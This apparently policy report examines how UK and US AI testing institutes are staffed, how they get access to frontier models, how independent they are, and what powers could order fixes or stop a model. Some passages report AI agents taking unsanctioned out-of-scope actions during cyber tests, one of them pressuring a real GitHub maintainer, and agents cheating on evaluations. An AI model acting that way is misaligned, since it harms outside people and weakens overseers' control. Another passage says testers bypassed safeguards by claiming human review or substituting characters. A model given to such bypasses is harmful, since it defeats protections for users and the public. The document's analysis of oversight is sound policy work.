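CAISI could borrow scientists from other federal agencies, universities or nonprofits for a fixed period, an arrangement called a secondment, without creating permanent posts. This would let it quickly bring in a virologist, for example, for a difficult evaluation. IFP regards secondments as stopgaps that could not staff even the $26 million version of CAISI. A borrowed expert may leave just after learning how the regulator works, and inspections and court cases can last longer than a secondment.

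#### Outside experts

The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 members. Its legal term began on 2 August 2025, but its work started late, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The AI Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. They could help the office understand an unfamiliar safeguard or decide whether a developer's evidence was convincing.

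The panel adds much more knowledge than working time. Assuming each of its 60 members spends two weeks a year on examinations, they would provide 120 person-weeks, as much as four full-time examiners in the earlier estimate. Even a month from each member would replace only about eight examiners.

The AI Office also consults over 100 specialists through its Expert Forum on Frontier AI. The forum's first findings were about how Europe could become more competitive, sovereign and secure in frontier AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). This advice is useful for policy, but it does not give the office staff to test safeguards.

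#### Automated testing

Software can run thousands of test questions overnight, and AI agents can search for jailbreaks continuously. AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests over four days in July, though unsanctioned actions by the agents showed that someone has to watch them. If automation halved the time spent testing models, the earlier estimate of 62 examiners would fall to 38.

IFP's budget relies on a similar saving. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could move engineers to other work after building the first set. That looks optimistic, because Epoch AI found that the most widely reported biological tests had quickly become too easy to show differences between models. If CAISI had to rebuild its tests every year, it would have to keep those engineers on testing, and $84 million would buy less than IFP expects.

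People also have to interpret the results. IFP notes that evaluators may need to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the question was faulty. They must also check whether a model succeeded by brute force. Cheating also complicates interpretation, and CAISI has published research on it in tests of AI agents. A regulator that used AI agents for most of its testing could employ fewer examiners, but those examiners would need enough skill to notice the agents' mistakes.

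## Access to models and the independence of the body

AISI and CAISI can test only what developers agree to show them. Critics conclude that they can't judge developers freely, because a developer might respond to an unwelcome finding by denying them access to its next model. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that developers have made access depend on favorable findings. There is better evidence that politicians in the United States have limited what the testers there do and publish.

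### Six kinds of access

An examiner who can use only the released product learns how the safeguards perform for an ordinary customer. Suppose the product answers 2 of 50 dangerous questions about biology. The examiner can't tell whether the safeguards blocked the other 48 or the model didn't know the answers. If a version without safeguards answers 40 of the 50, the examiner knows that the safeguards block most of the answers the model could give, and that a way around them would be dangerous.

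Internal documents, such as test results and incident logs, show whether a company ran the tests it promised. With a model's weights, a public body can run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see the questions, and retrain it as someone who stole it might. Companies use some models only internally, to help staff write software or do research, so outsiders need special permission to examine them. Examiners also need time before a model's release, while the developer can still change it.

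| Access | What an examiner can check | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released product | Safeguards as customers encounter them | Yes | Yes |
| Version with safeguards reduced | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Yes | Yes, frequently |
| Internal documents | Whether the company did what it promised | Some insight into development; extent undisclosed | Some information-sharing; extent undisclosed |
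| Weights of closed models | The effects of retraining, in tests the developer can't observe | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Models used only inside the company | Risks that arise without a release | Undisclosed | Some unreleased models; purpose undisclosed |
| Time before release | Problems the developer can still fix | Yes; minimum period undisclosed | Yes; minimum period undisclosed |

There is no agreement on how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that the EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. A regulator with a legal right to "adequate" access could still have to argue with developers over each kind of access in the table. Legislators could prevent this by listing the required kinds in the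 statute.

### What the voluntary agreements provide

AISI has relied on voluntary arrangements from the start. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute would not be a regulator, be responsible for release decisions or declare any system safe. By July 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI their recent core models before release, according to a minister's evidence to Parliament reported by eWeek. The minister did not list Meta, Microsoft or xAI. AISI also describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which it uses to support their decisions about safety, but it doesn't specify which documents it sees.

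CAISI's first agreements, announced in August 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified facilities. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests.

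CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not announce what had changed. It also did not announce a minimum testing period, whether developers may review findings before publication, or how easily a company can leave.

In June 2026, President Trump added another voluntary arrangement, in which developers give the US government a preview of their most capable models before any other partner sees them. The threshold for which models count is classified. The administration finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September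 agreement between the two, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework gives testers enough time or gives companies a say over the findings.

### How dependence could bias the testers

#### Threats to withdraw access

A developer could stop sharing its models after a harsh report. AISI is vulnerable to this because only three companies are on the minister's list, so losing one would leave it with two of those suppliers. Even without an explicit threat, staff could soften their conclusions because they feared losing access.

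No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn access from either institute over a finding, and the US government prompted the clearest interruptions of 2026. In September, AISI went 17 days without new models after a request from the White House. In June, the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) warned that Britain depends on commercial relationships that companies can alter or withdraw, although its main example was the June order, which was not a commercial decision.

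Companies also depend on governments. RUSI points out that being a trusted partner of the US government can help a developer win contracts, and that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. The Pentagon had applied that label to Anthropic in March. A developer in that position could hardly punish CAISI for a critical report. It would risk less by offending AISI, because the British government is a smaller customer and has passed no law that would let it retaliate.

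#### Control over what to test and when

Developers have more influence over timing. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it to the public. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months.

A short test can produce a misleading result even if everyone is honest. In the draft target for biological misuse discussed earlier, six testers each worked for 200 hours, which would take five weeks at 40 hours a week. If the developer allowed only one week, each tester would have 40 hours. Safeguards that take a tester 120 hours to defeat would pass, and the examiners would truthfully report that they had found no way to defeat them.

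#### Review before publication

A developer has good reasons to read a report before it is published, since the report might describe an unpatched flaw or reveal a trade secret. But the developer can also use the review to ask for gentler wording or a delay. Neither institute has disclosed its terms for such reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

The clearest case of unpublished results is in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. According to NIST, the most recent assessment on the centre's page is of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released with public weights in June. This would fit an effort to protect the companies that give CAISI access to their models, since it needs no company's permission to test a model that anyone can download. It would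 also fit an effort by politicians to favour American companies. Senator Budd's letter referred to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing, and such an order would explain why it stopped even if developers had applied no pressure.

#### Softer standards

A body might also ask less of companies to stay on good terms with them. AISI's guidance on evaluating safeguards lets developers take the required level of protection from their own frameworks. The more ordinary explanation for this is that AISI's founding paper gave it no role in deciding regulation, though it could also look like a favour to developers. If Parliament gave AISI that role and AISI still did not set the level, dependence on developers would be a more convincing explanation.

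### Critical findings and repaired safeguards

AISI has published worrying results about the companies it depends on. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Anthropic's model was more capable than earlier ones and significantly better at multi-step simulated attacks. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the finding was useful to Anthropic. The company was restricting the model because of its hacking abilities, and some observers thought the restriction was a publicity stunt. A government report that the abilities were real supported the company's position.

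Finding a weakness in a safeguard is a more direct criticism. In CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic, testers could get past the company's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But companies have more reason to publicise the faults they fix than those they don't. Narayan's statement that AISI's findings had changed models before release has the same limitation, since he did not say how many findings companies had ignored.

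The best evidence of AISI's independence is its *Incident Report* (2026) on that summer's cybersecurity tests. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI could switch off the companies' protective classifiers because it was a "trusted testing partner", and it risked that status by naming the companies.

AISI also criticised itself for not reconsidering its internet access policy quickly enough as models improved, and for having no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. AISI intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

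The report shows that AISI will name its suppliers when an incident has already affected outsiders. It can't show what AISI would do with an equally embarrassing result that only its own staff and the developer knew about. AISI may have had to disclose something in this case, because one agent had put pressure on a real maintainer on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and anyone involved could have made the story public. The report's caveats, for example that the companies do not sell the models in the configurations AISI tested, are relevant, and a laboratory with no ties to the companies would probably have included them, though a sceptic might see them as a favour to the developers.

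This evidence can't settle the question, because outsiders can't see which findings were suppressed or left out of published reports. A fair test would compare the unedited reports of two teams that examined the same model for the same length of time, one with a legal right of access and the other by agreement with the developer. The EU AI Office could provide the first of these reports if it evaluated a model that AISI had also tested. Researchers could also compare AISI's reports on closed models with its reports on models whose weights are public, although any differences might come from the models themselves.

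### Staff, partnerships and research money

Staff who move from developers to the body that tests their models bring loyalties that a right of access would not remove. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung once worked at OpenAI and now has a senior role in testing its models. Not all of AISI's leaders come from AI developers. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

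Officials also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, but an ordinary career move is not evidence that the official was lenient.

The removal of CAISI's director in the United States also shows why a clear rule on conflicts of interest is useful. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic to take the job in April 2026. Burns lost it after four days, when White House officials raised concerns about the connection to Anthropic. The concern would be reasonable for any testing body, but the administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons at the time. A written rule would have made it easier to tell whether officials were protecting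 CAISI's independence or punishing the company.

Governments also want other things from the companies they test. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, partly to explore using their models in public services. If AISI then found serious weaknesses in one of those models, the finding would embarrass any department that had adopted the model. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships" and warned against using superficial scrutiny to approve systems before they were ready.

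Companies have also contributed to AISI's research programmes. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers of its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. The government provides AISI's core budget, so a company couldn't stop the testing by withdrawing its contribution. A company might have more influence over the choice of research topics, for instance by favouring techniques it could use in its products over studies of when a developer should delay a release.

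SecureWorld's article adds that companies have a commercial motive to take part in CAISI's tests, because participants help define what "safe AI" means for national security, and attention to the threat increases demand for security products. Their influence over that definition would matter much more if CAISI's test methods later became legal requirements.

### Dependence on ministers

Ministers have changed the institutes' names and priorities without asking legislators to vote. AISI's 2023 founding paper listed four priorities for testing, one of which was societal impacts, including biased answers, psychological harm and effects on democracy. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, announced a new team on criminal misuse, and told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on deciding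 what counts as bias. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records his claim that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list.

Kyle said other parts of the department dealt with bias, but they did not have AISI's relationships with developers. If AISI had been writing required safeguards by then, a minister could have removed a whole subject from the standard with a written statement.

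The American changes went further. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the US institute's name in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to NIST, the renamed centre's tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If the centre also set American safeguards, adopting a European requirement it had opposed abroad would be awkward. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* describes Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September 2026, which gave the centre its third name in about 16 months.

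The centre's leadership has been equally unstable. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason. The head of NIST has since also been the centre's acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials in about April to help manage the centre. By October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

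ABC News reports that critics of the closer relationship fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, because the White House could pay for more thorough tests and still keep the results secret.

CAISI's dependence on the government is documented in decisions about who leads the centre and whom its staff answer to, whereas the evidence of pressure from developers is mostly indirect. The two kinds of dependence can also reinforce each other. A developer that disliked a finding could complain to White House officials rather than threaten CAISI's scientists, if those officials controlled the scientists' jobs and the publication of their findings.

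### What the remedies would cure

#### A legal right of access

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a British regulator to have the power to compel access to models, and Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already gives the AI Office that power. A regulator with this power could publish a harsh report without fearing that the developer would withhold its next model. If the law listed the six kinds of access, the developer also couldn't choose to show only the most flattering version of its model.

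But a British law could not override an American export order, so a US developer might be unable to obey both governments. Britain could keep the model off its market until AISI had tested it, but much of the harm would fall on British users, who would be unable to use it. The researchers at the Oxford Martin School suggest that Britain develop frontier AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. That would give AISI a model it could test freely, but would not help it test American ones.

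#### Fixed testing periods

The law could give examiners five weeks with the complete model and restart that period if the developer made a material change. This would solve the problems of late delivery and one-week tests.

The regulator would need enough staff to test models in the time allowed. On the earlier staffing estimate, a team of 40 examiners could test only two releases at once, so a third developer might wait five weeks for a test that had barely begun. Allowing the release at the deadline would be fairer to the company but would leave the public with an untested model. As a compromise, the regulator could take one short extension if it gave written reasons.

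#### A duty to publish

Of these remedies, only a duty to publish is aimed at interference from both developers and ministers. The regulator might have to publish its findings within 60 days of a model's release, except for unpatched flaws, classified details and genuine trade secrets. It would give a committee of legislators a list of everything it had withheld, with reasons. The developer could correct factual errors and publish a reply, but could not change the conclusions.

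Such a duty would have given Congress a legal basis for demanding CAISI's missing reports. A minister could still abuse the exception for classified material, especially one who could dismiss the body's director. The duty would therefore work best if the director had a fixed term and legal protection from dismissal.

#### Cooling-off rules

The regulator could bar its staff from assessing a former employer for two years, and from joining a developer for a year after they leave the regulator. It could also require them to sell any shares in the companies they assess. These rules would reduce the influence of old loyalties and the hope of a future job.

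They would also make it harder to recruit people from a very small pool. If two of a team's seven biologists had come from Anthropic, only five could test its models. A rule that covers only the former employer is better than a general ban on hiring from the industry, because those two could still test OpenAI's models. The waiting period after leaving would be more expensive, since few specialists would accept it unless the regulator paid them for part of that time.

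#### Fees paid through a public fund

The law could set developers' examination fees by a formula, such as a share of revenue, and send the money to a public fund. Developers would then pay for their own examinations without gaining influence over them. A company could not cut its payment after a bad report, and the regulator would not lose income if it displeased one large developer. The fund could also replace companies' direct contributions to research programmes. Ministers would still have influence if they decided each year how much of the fund the regulator could spend.

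### Would compulsion reduce cooperation?

The main argument against a legal right of access is also that developers might be less candid with a regulator, supplying only what the law demanded. Some evidence supports this. RUSI found developers reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator.

Voluntary cooperation can also be minimal. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office, which needed to decide whether a company had broken the law, found the documents insufficient. This doesn't show that compulsion produces better answers.

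National security testing raises a harder problem, because the government and the developer have to trust each other. A government tester may have to reveal classified knowledge about weapons to explain why a model's answer is dangerous. The developer has to let officials use its most capable model without safeguards and rely on them to keep it secure. Legislators can require a developer to hand over a model, but they can't easily require its best engineers to spend a week helping government scientists understand an unexpected result.

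The American experience is an imperfect guide to how well relying on goodwill works. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, but the companies that sign them are dealing with a government that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then cut off its foreign users. As RUSI puts it, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Some of the cooperation that supporters attribute to trust may come from fear of what the government would do otherwise.

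Legislators could keep most of the benefits of both approaches by making a minimum level of access compulsory and leaving the rest to agreement. The law would guarantee the regulator access to the complete model, a version without safeguards and the relevant documents, with enough time to test. Classified work, joint research and informal advice could remain voluntary, perhaps in a separate institute such as AISI. Developers would still have a reason to take part, because experts would help them find dangerous flaws before attackers did. The arrangement would fail if the regulator began to relax the compulsory minimum in return for voluntary cooperation, for example by accepting only two weeks of testing from a company that had shared its research generously.

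## Ordering corrections and stopping a model

A regulator with full access to a model may still lack the power to fix the problems it finds. When testing shows that a safeguard is too weak, someone needs the authority to order a repair, restrict who can use the model or take it off the market. In 2026 the Trump administration cut off one company's newest models and asked another company to hold one back, without a published standard or a law written for the purpose. It then accepted a promise that companies would write their own control standards.

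### From the June order to the December deadlines

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | Published criteria | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies; voluntary for developers | None; the tests and threshold are classified | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count |
| Restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export controls | None | Commerce Department, for one company |
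| Request to hold back GPT-5.6, June | None; a request | None | The administration, for one model |
| Testing framework, August | The June order; voluntary for developers | None by 10 September | Federal officials, who invited companies to review a draft |
| Joint Commitment, 29 September | None; a promise | Four general commitments | Each company |
| Deadlines, 3 December | None; a promise | Dates, but no level of protection | Each company |

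#### Voluntary reviews and compulsory restrictions

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order on voluntary reviews. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

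These tests measure what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards work, so a model with excellent safeguards could be covered just like one with none. The order does not define the safeguards that would make a covered model fit for release. The tests also check only for hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

Under section 3(c) of the order, section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. But this limit applies only to the voluntary programme, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

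Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. On 12 June, the department used them to issue the order on foreign nationals' access, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, from all customers. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) attributes the decision to fears that foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure. A particular vulnerability prompted the decision, but Bullock notes that people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was.

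Also in June, the administration asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI. SiliconANGLE instead describes an instruction to stagger the release, which might have let some customers use the model sooner. The administration needed no legal power to make a request, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. But any developer that had seen what happened to Fable 5 would have good reason to comply.

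In early August the White House invited companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft of the testing framework the June order called for. It had not published how companies would submit models, how officials would test them or what recommendations might follow. The companies could therefore comment on the rules for testing their models, but outside researchers could not.

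#### Promises without an enforcer

On 29 September the administration announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, its accord with six companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke that day of preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the promised controls, audits and board reviews. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", praised the companies' self-policing and said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. That is fair, but the difficulty is as much a reason to build public expertise as to rely on the companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, who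 directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, replied that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The accord had no dates at first. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed the following deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

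- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The standards are "internal", so each company sets its own minimum, and its auditor can check whether the company meets them but not whether they are adequate. The auditor could also start work a month before the standards existed, and Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

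The controls may also be narrow in what they cover. They are meant to ensure that models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. That aim responds to the summer's break-ins, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that behaves as expected while a customer uses it to plan a biological attack.

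### Was the government right to act without a standard?

If officials don't specify their criteria, which is ARI's complaint, a developer can't know what to fix. It might spend a month strengthening its defences against jailbreaks when officials were worried about who had access to the model. Other developers can't learn from the decision either, so the government may have to repeat the same argument with each of them.

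The voluntary programme has a milder version of this problem. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that officials will share test results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding. Because the evidence is classified and the order does not define a standard for covered models, a developer has little chance of challenging its model's designation.

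Bullock also criticizes the lack of due process, meaning a fair chance to answer the government's case, before Anthropic lost its customers. He argues that officials seemed surprised by the problem with Fable 5 and improvised with powers not designed for AI, some of which might not survive a legal challenge. He thinks this criticism holds even if the restriction was justified, because a good decision made this way gives no assurance that the next one will also be good.

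Unwritten criteria also leave room for favouritism. Anthropic received an order that shut off a model already on sale, while OpenAI received a request about a model it had yet to release. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so a suspicious reader could see the order as punishment. The difference could also have innocent explanations, because withdrawing a released model is more disruptive than delaying an unreleased one, and the two models may have posed different dangers. A published standard would at least have let outsiders check whether the government was treating similar risks alike.

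The administration has a reasonable defence of its actions in June. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Congress had not given any agency a power designed to stop an AI model. Officials who believed foreign attackers were about to benefit from the model could either use export controls, which suited the case poorly but worked quickly, or wait for a bill that might never pass.

Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, such as test questions and unpatched weaknesses. But they could still publish who makes the decision, what kind of evidence they need, how long a restriction lasts and how a company can appeal.

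The lack of a suitable statute is a better excuse for an emergency decision than for a policy that lasts for months. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, and an administration that opposes a new law can't keep citing the absence of one to justify improvised powers.

### ARI's 72-hour order

ARI wants Congress to create an emergency power for dangers the written standards did not anticipate. Only senior officials in offices named by the statute could use it, after hearing from technical advisers. They could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. They could also require a particular safeguard or recall a model that customers were already using. An order would go through four stages.

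1. The official issues the order, and it takes effect immediately.
2. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
3. If the government goes to court in time, the order stays in force while judges consider it on a fast timetable. It lapses if they have not ruled within a fixed period.
4. The court upholds the order only if there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The usual appeals are then available.

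In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would not. This fairly low standard of proof would help the government when the evidence was technical and incomplete, as it often is for a new model.

Under the 72-hour limit, an official who wanted to punish a company could interrupt its business for three days, but would then have to give a judge evidence or let the order lapse. ARI does not specify the length of the fixed period in the third stage. If it were 30 days, the government could stop a model for up to 33 days without persuading a judge.

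The quality of the order would also depend on the technical advice behind it. If CAISI gave that advice, a judge might reasonably question its independence, because the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Officials would find it harder to misrepresent the advisers' assessment if it were published with the order, apart from classified details.

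### Anthropic's draft and its threshold

Anthropic proposed a much narrower power in a confidential draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

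The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, because it could not issue the order itself. It would need to make a detailed case, separate from any finding by an independent evaluator. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

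Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. This deadline covers only notification, whereas ARI's 72-hour limit applies to an order already in force. The evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

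Stanciuc reports that the draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model, and Hashim adds that state legislatures and courts could not suspend one on the grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that blocking a dangerous model would probably be harder than under existing law. He also pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.

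Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it, which would explain the draft's main features. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have needed a judge's approval before Anthropic lost any customers. This is a real benefit, and it would protect Anthropic's competitors too. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

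An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. Amodei's November plan would let the government block risky training, which seems to give officials more power than the October draft did.

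The draft's $1 billion and 50-person figures attracted most of the headlines, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. The larger difference between the two is that the FRONTIER Act would let an official stop a model before going to court.

| | Restriction of Fable 5 | ARI's emergency order | FRONTIER Act's emergency order | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
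| Who decides | Commerce Department | Senior officials named in the statute | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Evidence needed | No published test | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the threshold |
| How long it lasts | Until the department lifts it | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Depends on the court's order |
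| Review | None before it took effect | A court has to approve any extension | A company can challenge a final order in court | The court decides before the model is blocked |

### A safeguard that fails before anyone is hurt

The designs differ most when testers find a serious weakness that nobody has yet used to cause harm. Suppose a developer released a model two weeks ago. Government testers test the model against the draft target for biological misuse described earlier, under which six testers may get usable answers to no more than 2 of 50 confidential questions. They find a jailbreak within 20 hours and get 14 usable answers. There is no sign that any customer has found the same method. The developer says an attacker would still need a laboratory, and that it will have a better classifier ready in six weeks.

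| Power | Could the government act? |
|---|---|
| A binding standard that includes the draft target | Yes, because the developer has missed the target |
| ARI's emergency order | Probably for 72 hours, and then only if a court finds that severe harm is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act's emergency order | Possibly, if the Secretary finds that a catastrophe is impending |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not |
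| The September accord | No; it could only ask the company to act |
| Export controls | Perhaps, but only against foreign access |

#### With a written standard

If the target were binding, the regulator would only have to show that the testers got 14 answers when the limit was 2, not predict an attack. It could then choose a remedy that fitted the problem. For example, it might give the developer two days to limit advanced biology help to verified researchers and six weeks to install the new classifier. Most customers would not notice either change, and the regulator would suspend the model only if the developer missed a deadline.

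ARI's blueprint goes further and would require every developer's framework to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. The government could therefore act on the failed test without using its emergency power. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act could also support a request for better safeguards without proof that an attack was imminent.

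If a halt is automatic, an examiner could stop a model simply by disputing one of its safeguards, and ARI gives no deadline for resolving the dispute. The developer might accept an unnecessary requirement because fighting it would cost more than complying. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the halt to the affected feature where possible and having an independent panel decide the dispute within about two weeks.

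#### With only an emergency power

Without a binding standard, the case for stopping the model would depend on whether the harm was imminent. The failed test shows that an attacker could get dangerous answers, but not that anyone is about to try. Officials might still use ARI's emergency power to stop the model over a weekend while the developer limited its answers about biology. To keep the order in force after that, they would need more evidence, such as a study showing that the answers greatly helped novices, account records of people looking for such answers, or signs that the jailbreak was spreading online.

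Anthropic's draft would make it hardest for the government to act. The model would stay on sale while the Commerce Department prepared its petition. A judge with no duty to defer to specialists would then have to decide whether a biological attack was imminent and weigh that risk against the certain disruption to the developer's customers. Courts can act within days if necessary, but only if the government can meet the legal test.

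The word "imminent" could exclude serious risks. Suppose the weakness creates a 1% chance, over a year, of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, and the attack would kill 200 times the draft's threshold of 50 deaths. But the chance of an attack in any particular week is only about 0.02%, and few judges would call that imminent. The FRONTIER Act's word "impending" might create the same problem, and so might the SAFE AI Act's emergency power if it covers only immediate dangers.

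Congress has good reason to reserve emergency powers for imminent harm, because officials could otherwise shut down a company over a speculative risk. But a regulator whose only power is to stop a model when harm is imminent will have to ignore most failed safeguards or exaggerate the danger.

#### With the powers used in 2026

The September accord would leave the decision to the developer. Its auditor might discover the weakness but could not require the developer to fix it, and the developer's internal standards might not cover biological misuse. The administration could ask the developer to restrict the model, as it asked OpenAI to do in June.

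Export controls could work faster, but they are poorly suited to this risk. A developer that could reliably check its customers' nationality might cut off foreigners and continue to serve Americans, who could use the same jailbreak. The developer also wouldn't know which repair would get the restriction lifted unless officials specified it.

These powers would do little about a model whose weights were already public. A regulator could order the developer to stop distributing it, but people who had downloaded copies could keep using them and remove the safeguards. The regulator would therefore have to test open-weight models against the standard and order any corrections before the weights were released.
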